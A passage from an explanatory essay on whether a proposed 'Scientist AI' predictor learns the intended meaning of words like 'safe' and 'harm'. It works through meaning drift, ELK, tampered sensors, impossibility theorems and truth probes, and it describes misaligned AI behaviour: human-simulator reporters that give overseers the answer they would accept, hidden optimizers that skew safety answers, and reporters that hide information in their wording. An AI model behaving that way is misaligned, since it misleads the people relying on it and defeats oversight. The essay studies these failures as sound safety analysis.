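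People judge one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they don't learn these assumptions from observation. Lewis's principles are assumptions of this kind, since requiring Karl to act for good reasons rules out the blundering staff. Lewis wrote that if anyone proved that two quite different interpretations perfectly satisfied all the known constraints, this would show that some constraints were still missing. The theorem doesn't refute him, but it means that the missing constraints must come from something other than behaviour.

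### What a learned world model adds

Quine's linguist had only the speakers' reactions to go on. A Predictor of the kind Bengio and colleagues propose would also have a prior, verified observations and the words of millions of people. These would narrow the range of interpretations a great deal, but not to one.

A prior that favours short descriptions will give less weight to contrived meanings such as "germ-free on weekdays and clear at weekends", which takes longer to describe than "germ-free". It doesn't help with sign reversals, because the reversed pair is about as short as the original. The prior may even favour treating speakers as having no beliefs or goals. The planner that only reproduces the observed policy is much like an ordinary language model, which describes what people say without explaining why they say it.

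The rule that a claim's truth must always be among its candidate causes works against this. In effect, the designers have built in a weak form of charity, since the Predictor must include the possibility that the speaker is right but can assign it a low probability.

Verified observations establish the state of the wells, which is why the resident's second use of "clean" was so informative. But nobody can observe what she believes or wants, so a statement such as "she wants residents to be warned" can never enter the data as a fact.

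Shared vocabulary helps most with ordinary differences of meaning. Suppose ten residents know that a clear glass of water is contaminated, and nine of them refuse to call it clean. Assume people would call such water clean 5 per cent of the time if "clean" means "germ-free" and 95 per cent of the time if it means "clear". The ten responses then favour "germ-free" over "clear" by 19⁸, or about 17 billion, to 1. This calculation assumes that the residents respond independently and all use the word in the same sense.

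Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, also came to think that one should interpret a whole kind of creature rather than an isolated individual. He compared this to how we interpret a faulty pocket calculator. We still take one of its internal states to store a certain number, because the same state stores that number in other calculators of the same model.

A whole community can share an error, or use a word in a way that only looks like an error. People long called whales fish. They may have had a false belief about whales, or "fish" may have meant any large animal that swims in the sea. If they kept the word after learning that whales breathe air and suckle their young, that would favour the broader meaning. If nobody at the time considered the question, more text of the same sort wouldn't settle it. Lewis held that when several interpretations tie for best, the meaning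 is indeterminate wherever they conflict, and that one option is to accept only what they agree on. A Predictor could follow this by giving confident answers only where the likely interpretations agree.

The remaining uncertainty is often harmless for questions about the water. Scheming staff and blundering staff would issue the same leaflets in the same circumstances, so a leaflet is equally strong evidence about the well either way. The uncertainty matters more for questions about people, such as what the staff want or whether residents would object to a plan. A guardrail judging whether an action goes against somebody's wishes would depend on assumptions about human rationality that no amount of behavioural data could confirm.

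### Attributing beliefs to an AI system

The same problem arises when researchers ask what an AI system itself believes or wants. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares this version with Davidson's, which starts from behaviour, and Lewis's, which starts from all the physical facts. For a neural network, researchers can start from the computational facts, including its weights, activations and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. Lewis's all-knowing interpreter was a fiction, but researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of a network's computations.

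Chalmers sets the goal of building a "thought logging" system, which would record an AI's goals, judgements and probabilities over time. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move would achieve it. The log would have to identify the attitude as well as the content, since a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may be aiming to cause one.

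Existing theories of how internal states get their content don't yet settle such questions. Some identify what a state represents by what it carries information about, which works well for perception but less well for ideas such as democracy. Others identify it by how the system uses the state. Chalmers thinks these use-based theories work better for abstract ideas but often leave many aspects of content undetermined, and he notes that theorists increasingly combine the two approaches.

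He also considers whether a language model's attitudes are about words or about the world. He calls the question tricky but thinks such models can represent at least the structure of the world. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty in their formal work by assuming that every variable has a unique name and that questions to the system use those names.

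Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix gives an example of how examining a person's internal computation can help identify what she wants. Alice calls a bet at poker, either because she wants Bob's money or because she wants to flatter him by losing. If she is running a program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is high, she wants the money. If the program estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is low, she wants to flatter him. Her action is the same in both cases, and we can tell her motive from the code only if the variable labelled as her cards really stands for her cards.

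Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, run into this problem when labelling examples of deception. They consider it difficult at best to attribute beliefs and goals to current language models, and think the evidence may not settle which ones a model has. A model told to play a deceptive character may intend to mislead someone or may only be following the story. If a model contradicts an answer it gave in another conversation, it may be lying, or the new prompt may have changed what it believes, which would make the second answer honest.

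## Fixing what a natural-language question asks of the model

To answer "Is the water from well nine safe?", the model has to connect those words to something it has estimated. In older probabilistic models, designers made the connection by hand, for example by labelling a variable "lead level" and supplying lead readings for it. In his November 2025 talk, Bengio said that most variables in Scientist AI would have no such examples and would get their meaning from text describing them.

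In the formal version by Bengio and colleagues, every valid statement names a variable that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. The user's question becomes the statement "The water from well nine is safe", and the answer is the probability that its variable is 1. "You can safely drink from well nine" is a different string, so it names a different variable. The definitions don't make the two variables equal, so the Predictor has to learn from the data that they are correlated and that both are about the water.

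### Asking about the water and asking about an expert

Asking a model about "it is true that x" is also different from asking about "an expert would say x". Bengio said that the second would get the answer an ordinary language model gives, which is what a person would write.

For well nine, Bayes' rule gave a probability of 0.19 that the water is safe. Suppose a chemist is about to test the water with a standard method that misses some contaminants. Chemists using this method call safe water safe 95 per cent of the time and unsafe water safe 30 per cent of the time, so the probability that the chemist will call the water safe is 0.95 × 0.19 + 0.30 × 0.81, or 0.42. The utility calls safe water safe 98 per cent of the time and unsafe water safe 80 per cent of the time, so the probability that its next leaflet will call the water safe is 0.83. The last column is for the case where news of a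 sewage leak beside the well lowers the probability that the water is safe to 0.02.

| Statement put to the model | Probability | After news of the leak |
|---|---|---|
| The water from well nine is safe | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| A chemist who tested the well would call it safe | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| The utility's next leaflet will call it safe | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| A sentence in the existing text beginning "The water from well nine is" ends in "safe" | 0.70 | 0.70 |

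All these answers are correct, but only the top row helps someone decide whether to drink the water.

The chemist's row gets closer to the top row as the chemist gets better. With an error rate of 1 per cent, the row would be 0.20. If we tried to close the remaining gap by asking an ordinary language model what a perfectly reliable expert would say, the model would have to extrapolate from fallible experts and from fiction, because no such expert has written anything.

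A question phrased as factual can still be about people. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what, "factually", an expert chemist would do to synthesize LSD. They would bar users from asking about the behaviour of agents, mainly to prevent misuse. Ordinary wording can also turn a question about the world into one about opinion without anyone noticing. A good Predictor might confidently answer yes to "Is well nine considered safe?" even if the well is unsafe.

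### How the words get their meaning

The design relies on the same words appearing in many places. If a resident says "the water from well nine contains lead", the hypothesis the Predictor has to judge is the same string without the attribution to the resident. Bengio and colleagues argue that learning one representation of the string for both uses is the most efficient way to compress the data.

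They also expect the model to combine parts it has learned separately, as with the king and his brother. It could learn what "contains more than 10 micrograms of lead per litre" means from laboratory results for other wells, and what "well nine" refers to from pumping records.

A model that gives a word the wrong meaning should score worse, because that meaning will fit some of the data badly. Suppose "safe" came to mean "approved by the utility" in the model. This meaning would fit the leaflets very well, so the evidence against it would have to come from other records. Suppose also that the intended meaning predicts the laboratory's result correctly for 99 per cent of wells, and that the utility's approval does so for 82 per cent. Four test results would typically favour the intended meaning by only about 2 to 1, but a hundred would favour it by about 7 million to 1. The evidence for the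 intended meaning is therefore strong for words that appear in many measurements and weak for words that hardly ever do.

### Drift, and a check against ordinary language models

After Bengio's talk, someone asked which part of the programme would be hardest. He answered that the meaning of a latent variable might drift. He had arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the variables' meanings match how a normal language model would interpret them.

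An ordinary language model is a reasonable reference for meaning because it has learned from text how people use words. But it has also learned people's mistakes. Asked about well nine, it might give "safe" a probability of 0.70 where the Predictor gives 0.19. The gap could come from drift in meaning, or it could be the correction the design is meant to make. Training the Predictor to close the gap would teach it to repeat what people say.

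A better version of the check would compare the models' judgements about meaning. The builders could ask both models whether "potable" means the same as "safe to drink", or whether safe water can contain a lethal dose of arsenic. The models could agree on these questions and still disagree about well nine. Some questions would still mix meaning with belief, as they do for human speakers. If most writers assumed that clear water was safe, a language model might treat clarity as part of what "safe" means and then mark a correct Predictor as having drifted.

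Bengio and colleagues answer the worry about drift differently, arguing that drift is dangerous only if many variables drift together in a direction that allows a particular harm, and that training doesn't reward such a pattern. This argument applies to catastrophes that require many coordinated errors, but a Predictor that had drifted only on the word "safe" could still mislead a town about whether its water is safe.

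### When the model's concepts don't match ours

Drift attaches the wrong concept to a name, whereas in an ontology mismatch the model may have no concept that corresponds to the name. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and points out that tampering with the cameras can make a disaster look fine. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault. A model is excellent at predicting what the cameras will see over the next hour, but its owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay in the vault, or whether someone will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake in its place.

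The model might make its predictions by tracking light, surfaces and particles, without any single variable for "the diamond is in the vault". Somebody would then have to work out which combinations of its variables mean that the diamond is there. The owner could check a proposed combination against the camera footage on ordinary days, but not when someone has tampered with the cameras.

Friedl and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the model's picture of the world contains the same variables as the world itself. In their conclusion, they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's world model.

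The history of science has easy and hard cases, and Neptune is an easy one. Friedl and colleagues describe how astronomers inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Galle's observation corrected the calculated position by one degree, but the astronomers were right that the planet existed, so their questions about it still made sense.

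Questions about phlogiston are harder to interpret. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things released this substance, and that a candle in a closed jar went out when the air could absorb no more of it. Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry instead explained burning by the uptake of oxygen, without phlogiston. Suppose one of the earlier chemists asked a model that had learned only modern chemistry whether the air in a jar was full of phlogiston. The literal answer is no, because there is no such substance. But if the question really means "is this the kind of air that puts out candles?", the answer may be yes. A Predictor that understood water better than we do might face the same choice between interpretations when we asked whether a well was "contaminated".

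Scientist AI reduces the problem by having the Explainer state causes in natural language, which pushes the system towards concepts that people have words for. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network's internal representations could still contain beliefs it can't express as statements.

### "Safe" and "harm"

Even when the model shares our concepts, many of our words are vague. Bengio and colleagues require that the Predictor not confidently rule out the intended reading unless the data logically exclude it. Any remaining ambiguity should make its answer less certain.

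Suppose the water from well seven has a 0.60 chance of meeting the legal limits and a 0.20 chance of being fit for a baby. If the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.7 to "safe" meaning "legal" and 0.3 to it meaning "fit for a baby", it should answer 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.48. This average is correct but not much use to a parent. It would be better to ask about each meaning separately, or to replace "safe" with something measurable, such as "a sample taken on 3 May would contain less than 5 micrograms of lead per litre". That wording is much clearer, but it doesn't cover bacteria.

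The definition of "harm" matters more, because the guardrail depends on it. Bengio and colleagues leave it to the designers to specify a harmful event, and say that doing this well enough to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. One of their examples is severe mental-health harm to a given number of initially healthy users. Even with an exact number, someone still has to decide what counts as severe.

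Their guardrail withholds an output if it would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by at least a set amount. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the guardrail has to judge a proposal to reopen well seven:

| Meaning of "harm" | Probability if the well stays shut | Probability if it reopens | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone goes to hospital | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.18 |
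| Someone has an upset stomach | 0.100 | 0.300 | 1.35 |
| Equally likely to mean either | 0.055 | 0.156 | 1.16 |
| 2 per cent likely to mean an upset stomach, otherwise hospital | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.41 |

If the Predictor is uncertain which meaning the designers intended, the broader one is enough to block the proposal. Bengio and colleagues intend ambiguity to make the guardrail more cautious in this way. The protection fails in the last row because the Predictor assigns too much probability to "harm" meaning a hospital visit.

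### Questions that assume something false

"Has the utility repaired the leak at well eight?" assumes that there was a leak. Bertrand Russell counted a statement with a false assumption, like "the present king of France is bald", as false, while P. F. Strawson held that it is neither true nor false. A system that accepts only statements with a truth value has to do something like what Russell did and state the assumption explicitly, as in "there was a leak at well eight, and the utility has repaired it".

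If the probability of a leak is 0.05 and the utility would have repaired one with probability 0.90, the probability that there was a leak and the utility repaired it is 0.045. A user who saw only that figure might conclude that the leak was probably still there, when most likely there never was one. The system should therefore also report the probability of the question's assumption that there was a leak. Fornasiere and colleagues list identifying meaningless questions among the abilities the generator should add, but don't describe how it would do so.

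### Moral questions

A user can replace a moral question with a factual one, such as whether most residents think it is wrong to sell the water, but the answer doesn't settle the moral question. Bengio said that society should decide what is right and wrong, preferably democratically, and that people should define the red lines for such systems. If a town decided that nobody may sell water with more than 5 micrograms of lead per litre, the Predictor would only have to estimate the water's lead concentration.

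### What the context adds

The answer also depends on the context x in Q(y | x). The ideal posterior treats everything in both the context and the dataset as true, so Bengio and colleagues require newly imported documents to be contextualized first. Otherwise, a user who pasted in the utility's leaflet would be telling the model that the water is safe, not that the utility said so.

Accurate context can also mislead the model. Suppose the owner of a private well gives it three test results, all of which passed. If a safe well passes 98 per cent of tests and an unsafe one 70 per cent, three passes raise the probability that the well is safe from 0.50 to 0.73. But if the owner ran ten tests and picked out three that passed, the probability should stay at about 0.50, because even an unsafe well would nearly always pass at least three. The context therefore has to include how the owner chose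 the results.

The context may also contradict a record in the dataset, which can leave the ideal posterior undefined, just as two contradictory records can. The Predictor would still return a number between 0 and 1, and the user could not tell from it that anything was wrong.

### Turning an uncertain question into a definite one

Whether someone will fall ill next month has no settled answer today. Asking about the ideal posterior instead makes the question definite, as with well eleven. Bengio's example of such a question was whether the probability of a future harm lies between 0.90 and 0.95.

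Asking about the ideal posterior distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty that can look the same in a single probability. A Predictor might give 0.50 both to "this fair coin will land heads" and to "the googolth digit of pi is even". The ideal posterior is about 0.50 for the coin, but it is either 0 or 1 for the digit, because an ideal reasoner would have done the calculation. If asked whether the ideal posterior lies between 0.45 and 0.55, a good Predictor should answer yes for the coin and no for the digit, even though it doesn't know the digit.

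Interval questions also give a guardrail a definite rule. If the Predictor's answer Q is always within δ of the ideal posterior P_n, then:

l + δ < Q < h − δ implies l < P_n < h

If an answer can differ from the ideal posterior by up to δ = 0.03, no answer can establish that the posterior lies between 0.90 and 0.95, because that interval is narrower than 2δ. With the same margin of error, a guardrail that must keep a risk below 0.10 could approve only actions with an estimated risk below 0.07.

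The conversion makes the probability definite, but "The probability that the water is safe lies between 0.90 and 0.95" is still as vague as the word "safe". Bengio and colleagues rely on their separate assumption about language to handle this vagueness. The answers are also hard to check, because nobody can calculate the ideal posterior for a real town's water.

### Tests a builder could run

Bengio and colleagues propose several tests of whether factual statements have their intended meaning, including paraphrase, translation, contradiction and entailment (whether one statement follows from another). They report no results. A builder could combine these with measurements left out of training:

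| Test | Example | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase and translation | An English sentence about well nine and its French translation should get the same probability | A wrong meaning shared by every wording |
| Negation | "Safe" and "not safe" should add up to 1 | A wrong meaning whose negation is wrong in the same way |
| Entailment | "Safe for everyone" can't be more probable than "safe for adults" | A wrong meaning with the same logical structure |
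| Factual and speaker-based pairs | "The water is safe" and "the utility would say the water is safe" should get different answers if the utility is unreliable | A variable that follows some other source, such as the inspector |
| Held-out measurements | The Predictor's answers should match laboratory results it has never seen | Errors on subjects that nobody measures |

Suppose "safe" had come to mean "approved by the utility". The Predictor would give about 0.83 to every wording of "the water from well nine is safe" and 0.17 to every wording of its negation, so it would pass the paraphrase and negation tests. Comparing the factual question with the question about the utility would reveal the error, because both would get 0.83.

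The negation test also needs care with questions that assume something false. If "the utility has repaired the leak" and "the utility has not repaired the leak" both imply that there was a leak, and the probability of a leak is only 0.05, the Predictor should give them probabilities that add up to 0.05.

Held-out measurements are the strongest of these tests because they don't depend on the model's other answers. If the Predictor gave "safe" a probability of about 0.8 for fifty wells, the laboratory should find about forty of them safe, give or take three. If it found only twenty-five, something would be wrong, but the result wouldn't show whether the Predictor had misunderstood "safe" or misjudged the wells.

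A Predictor could also pass by treating "the water is safe" as "the laboratory would judge the water safe". To tell these two meanings apart, the builder would need wells where the laboratory later found its own result was wrong, and there may be very few.

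## Whether the trained model reports the truth or what people would accept as true

A Predictor that takes "the water is safe" to mean "the laboratory would judge the water safe" is a human simulator, because it answers with what a judge would accept. Christiano and colleagues described this failure in their report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), using the example of a diamond in a vault.

### The guarded vault

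The vault has many sensors and machines for stopping thieves. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't work the machines, so an AI system operates them. The system contains a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. The owner judges some of the predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate those judgements. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video this second model rates well.

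The search may find actions that swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera, because the video would still look fine. But to predict footage from a tampered camera, the forecasting model must in some sense represent that the camera no longer shows the room. Suppose developers add a reporter, a part of the network that uses the forecasting model's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on its pedestal?" They can train it only on scenes they understand, such as those in which a weak AI works the machines and any tampering is obvious.

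Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- The direct reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, puts the forecasting model's own conclusions into the owner's terms. If the model tracks what is at each point in space, the reporter finds the diamond among those points and checks whether that place is inside the vault.
- The human simulator looks only at the footage, the actions and the predicted video, and works out what the owner would conclude from them.

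A model that reports the truth and one that simulates what the owner would believe earn the same score in training unless the owner mislabels a scene. The simulator then scores higher because it copies the mistake. Adding cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on that, because a clever enough plan might defeat any set of cameras, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

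Real networks don't reason as tidily as these two reporters. Christiano and colleagues reply that a training method should at least work in the tidy case. In their procedure, a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" looks for a possible situation where it fails. A counterexample therefore shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail in practice.

### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

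Early in 2022 the centre where they worked held a contest for solutions. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000. Most of the proposals looked for some difference between the two reporters that training could reward or penalize:

| Remedy | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the forecasting model's internal state | The simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a faked video | The simulator uses the internal state as a source of random numbers and picks any situation the owner would think possible |
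| Penalize a reporter that would help to predict people's beliefs | The simulator has to contain a model of people | A scrambled simulator is hard to adapt to any other use |
| Reward answers that help a second AI system with a task | True information is useful | The reporter hides information in its wording, or in answers to questions where people are unsure |
| Penalize answers that jump when the situation hardly changes | The simulator changes its answer abruptly once tampering becomes invisible | The internal state may not change smoothly as the situation does |
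| Penalize drawing on many parts of the internal state | The simulator needs different parts from the direct reporter | Working out what the owner will believe sometimes takes fewer parts than working out the truth |
| Compress the internal state before the reporter sees it | With less detail, it should be harder to guess what people will believe | The best compression may itself work by simulating people, since it can discard everything they wouldn't understand |

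The example given for the penalty on jumps is a thief who raises a screen showing a film of the diamond, faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two camera frames. The simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that all is well, although the tenth theft was almost the same as the ninth. The counterexample is a forecasting model that stores its picture of the world as sentences, where a small change to the text, such as adding "not", can greatly change the meaning. Scientist AI states its latent variables as sentences, so the penalty would work badly for it.

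The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that survived the counterexamples it had already listed, so a prize didn't mean that a method worked. Several of the counterexamples depend on the assumption that simulating people is simpler or faster than reporting directly, which would have to be tested on real networks.

### A sensor in a tank of clean water

The same problem can arise when a town counts a well as verified if its automatic sensor reports clean water. Suppose somebody has moved the sensor at well twelve into a tank of clean water, so the well counts as verified. The sensor also logs the water level, which should fall whenever the pump runs but has stayed constant for a month. The utility's staff never look at that log.

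Suppose the prior probability that the water is safe is 0.80, and that people move the sensor to a tank at 5 per cent of unsafe wells and 0.1 per cent of safe ones. A sensor in its well passes safe water 98 per cent of the time and unsafe water 2 per cent of the time, while a sensor in a tank always passes. A pass raises the probability that the water is safe to 0.98. If the log also shows a constant level, which has a probability of 0.001 when the sensor is in the well and 0.9 when it is in a tank, the probability that the water is safe falls to 0.14.

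| Question | Direct reporter | Human simulator | Model that withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the sensor pass the water? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the water safe? | 0.14 | 0.98 | Unknown |
| Has somebody moved the sensor? | 0.93 | 0.01 | Unknown |

At wells where nobody has touched the sensor, the direct reporter and the simulator give much the same answers. At well twelve, a guardrail that relied on the simulator would let people drink the water, while one that relied on either of the other models would not.

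### The claim that a model may withhold but will not lie

Bengio argued in his November 2025 talk that his design would produce one of the two safer models. He treated the Predictor as a classifier that labels statements "true", "false" or "unknown". The designers train it on statements whose truth they are sure of, and with enough data and computing power it learns to identify what follows from them. It might discover methods of deduction that people don't have. At worst, it would confirm only what people could deduce with their own methods and answer "unknown" to the rest.

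People could therefore trust the system's confident answers, even if they couldn't rely on its failure to give one. Bengio considered this enough for safety, because people shouldn't take an action unless the system can establish that the risk is below the limit.

The argument has a gap at well twelve. Bengio's worst case is a model that copies careful people, who say "unknown" when they don't know, but the simulator in the table copies people who are confident and wrong. Training only on statements known to be true removes confident mistakes from the factual records, but the model must still answer questions those records don't cover.

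Bengio and colleagues formally define epistemic caution. A model fails it by answering 0.98 when the ideal posterior is 0.14, but not by answering 0.50 when the posterior is 0.99, so the definition lets a model withhold information.

But the convergence that the proof assumes would eliminate withholding as well as overconfidence, except where the posterior itself is uncertain. Only the definition of failure treats the two differently. The proof gives no reason why a Predictor with limited training should err towards "unknown" rather than towards what people believe.

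### Knowledge that the system can't put into words

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and they claim to elicit only the knowledge that the system can express in language. A convincing but false explanation should be penalized, because its probabilities will be inconsistent with each other.

Suppose the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.98 to "safe", based on the sensor being in the well. It must then also assign a probability to the constant water level if the sensor is in the well. If it has learned from other wells that this probability is 0.001, its answer for well twelve conflicts with the log, and the training objective penalizes it. But the conflict is detected only if the Explainer mentions the sensor's position or training tests the answer against the log in some other way.

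Beliefs that exist only in the network's internal activity could escape this check. The most worrying case is a part of the network that pursues its own goal, giving sensible explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues argue that such an optimizer would have to either reveal its goal in the explanations or make consistent errors across many safety questions. They expect these error patterns to be extremely rare among untrained networks and to raise the training loss, so they conclude that their safety theorem doesn't need a full solution to ELK.

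This is a reasonable argument against a hidden schemer that arises by chance, but it is less convincing against a simulator, which answers as people would. That one simple rule produces errors in the same direction wherever people are fooled. It also fits most of the data well, so training could make it more common. The theorem allows for such an increase, which Bengio and colleagues expect to be small but haven't measured.

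### What the impossibility theorems prove

Friedl and colleagues formalized the ELK problem mathematically in June 2026. They distinguish the real environment from the model's picture of it. An answer about a variable is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value to which the model assigns the highest probability.

Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen. If the linesmen are 99 per cent accurate and make a rare mistake, a referee who trusts them is honest but not truthful. A referee who overrules perfect linesmen because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes is also honest but not truthful, this time because his own picture of the world is wrong.

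Their first result is that if the available evidence settles a question and the model is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Developers who can check whether answers are true can therefore encourage honesty by rewarding the true ones. This becomes difficult when the evaluator can be wrong.

Theorem 5.1 concerns evaluators who make mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict. On at least one training question, the model's best guess about the evaluator's verdict then differs from its best guess about the truth. The reward depends on the verdict, so any model that maximizes reward answers that question with something it doesn't believe. Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because the model can't predict them.

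Theorem 5.2 covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues use the example of an engineer who correctly labels ordinary code but would miss subtle bugs planted by an adversary. The proof runs as follows:

1. During training, the rule "give the most probable answer" and the rule "give the answer the evaluator will accept" reward exactly the same behaviour.
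2. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong and the rules require different answers.
3. A model that follows the second rule perfectly has a perfect training record.
4. If the training method is indifferent between the two models, meaning that for all the developers know it could produce either, it may produce the simulator.

The theorem shows that a simulator is possible, but not how probable it is. Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems that aren't agents, such as Scientist AI, and cite the plan that Bengio's group published in February 2025. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both this paper and the July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Theorem 5.2 rules out certainty for one kind of training, while the safety theorem in the July paper puts an upper limit on a probability.

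The theorems also cover only models that give a single best guess, whereas the Predictor gives probabilities, which random errors do affect. Suppose the water is safe with probability 0.95 and a checker is wrong 5 per cent of the time at random. Under a standard scoring rule, the model scores best by giving the probability that the checker will say "safe", which is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.905. Errors of this kind make the model less confident, which is safer than making it more confident.

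### Whether the labeller acts as an evaluator

In the Scientist AI design, nobody grades the Predictor's answers. But the ideal posterior treats every factual record as certain, so the best answer on those statements is whatever the labeller entered, which makes the labeller the evaluator for factual records.

Suppose the labellers entered "the water is safe" as a fact whenever a sensor passed a well. Sensors in tanks would make some of these entries wrong, and the Predictor could learn to predict those mistakes from the water-level logs. Much as in Theorem 5.1, the best-scoring answer for a well like well twelve would be "safe". Under the strict definition of a factual observation, the labellers would enter only that the sensor reported clean water, which is true, so there would be no mistake to copy. The theorem is a strong reason for the designers to keep to that definition and not enter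 broader scientific conclusions as facts.

All other statements have no verdict to imitate, so Theorem 5.2 doesn't apply to them in its original form. But the theorem follows from a more general result about any two goals that reward the same behaviour in training. A training method that is indifferent between a model that pursues the intended goal and one that pursues the other may produce the wrong model. So whether the design escapes the problem depends on whether its training is indifferent between the two.

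### Whether the training is indifferent

In theory, the objective determines the Predictor's answers even to queries that nobody can check, because it reaches zero only when the Predictor matches the ideal posterior on every query. If one Predictor answers 0.14 for well twelve and another answers 0.98, the objective can be zero for at most one of them. The prior lets the objective favour one answer where there is no feedback.

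This moves the question from the training to the posterior. Suppose two accounts of the word "safe" fit the records. On the plain account it describes the water, and on the other it describes what somebody who saw only the sensor's result would conclude. The posterior averages over the two accounts:

| Odds between the two accounts | Posterior for "the water from well twelve is safe" |
|---|---|
| 32 to 1 for the plain account | 0.17 |
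| Even | 0.56 |
| 32 to 1 for the other account | 0.96 |

The best argument for Bengio's claim is that a posterior can stay uncertain between the two accounts, while a method that selects one reporter may select the simulator. If the posterior doesn't clearly favour either account, it gives an intermediate probability, which a guardrail would treat as "unknown". It is confidently wrong only if the prior and the data strongly favour the wrong account.

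Discovered tampering can shift these odds. If the laboratory later verified that the water from a similar well was unsafe, that finding would have had a probability of 0.857 under the plain account and 0.017 under the other, favouring the plain account by about 50 to 1. Three such findings would turn odds of 32 to 1 against the plain account into more than 3,000 to 1 in its favour.

A third account would also fit this evidence. In this account, "safe" describes what people will conclude once they have discovered everything they ever will. It agrees with the plain account about every case of tampering that has come to light, and differs only about cases that nobody ever uncovers. No record can distinguish these two accounts, so only the prior can favor one over the other.

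It's hard to predict which account a prior for short descriptions would favour. Most of the records are communication acts, so the network has to model people in detail anyway, and answering as they would might add little complexity. But it also has to model the water to explain what people say. Questions about what people would say also have their own wording, so the network has less reason to use the factual wording for them.

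A real network may also settle on one account instead of averaging, as training settles on one reporter in the vault. Nobody has yet trained a Predictor to find out. If sensors mislead people about only one well in a thousand, a simulator will match the posterior almost everywhere, so its loss will be very close to the minimum and the objective will do little to correct it.

### When the claim holds

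The claim that the model may withhold but won't lie holds if the Predictor stays close to the ideal posterior, the factual records contain only what the designers observed, and the evidence doesn't strongly favour the wrong meaning. The proof doesn't establish any of these conditions. The designers can largely ensure the second through careful labelling, but they would have to establish the other two by experiment, especially on cases where people were fooled and later learned the truth.

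Even then, an honest answer can be false. Suppose whoever moved the sensor had also faked the water-level log without leaving a trace. The ideal posterior would then be 0.98, and a perfectly honest Predictor would call the water safe. The forum post *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* makes the same point about a thief who fakes every sensor reading. No method can handle that case even in principle, so a system needs some real readings.

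The Predictor can still be right about how often people tamper with sensors. If people moved the sensors at half of all unsafe wells instead of 5 per cent, a pass would raise the probability of "safe" only to 0.88, and a guardrail with a strict limit would block the action. To estimate the tampering rate correctly, the system would need records of past tampering, including tampering by people who knew how the system worked.

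The post also describes a thief who can run the system, see what it predicts and do the opposite. Suppose a contractor will contaminate well twelve tomorrow if the system publishes a probability of at least 0.5 that the water will be safe. The water will be safe with probability 0.1 if he acts and 0.9 if he doesn't, so no published number can be right. Bengio and colleagues allow for such cases by having the surrounding program release the number that comes closest. Here that is about 0.5, which is wrong by about 0.4 whether or not he acts. The program can also decline to release a prediction, which would be better in this case.

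## Experiments on reading out what a model takes to be true

The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers training methods that judge a model only by its behaviour. Another approach leaves training unchanged and looks inside an ordinary language model for signs of what it takes to be true. As the model reads a sentence, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. If the model represents whether the sentence is true, the activations may contain a pattern that reflects this even when the model's answer is false. Researchers search for the pattern with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score.

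### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on labelled sentences may learn the labellers' mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works like this:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
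2. Record the activations for both versions and subtract each group's average, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes".
3. Train a probe p, which turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, to minimize this loss averaged over all the questions:

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term penalizes a pair of probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Suppose the question is whether well nine is safe, and the probe assigns 0.9 to the "Yes" version and 0.2 to the "No" version. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the resulting probability that the well is safe is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.85. If the probe assigned 0.5 to both versions, the loss would be 0.25.

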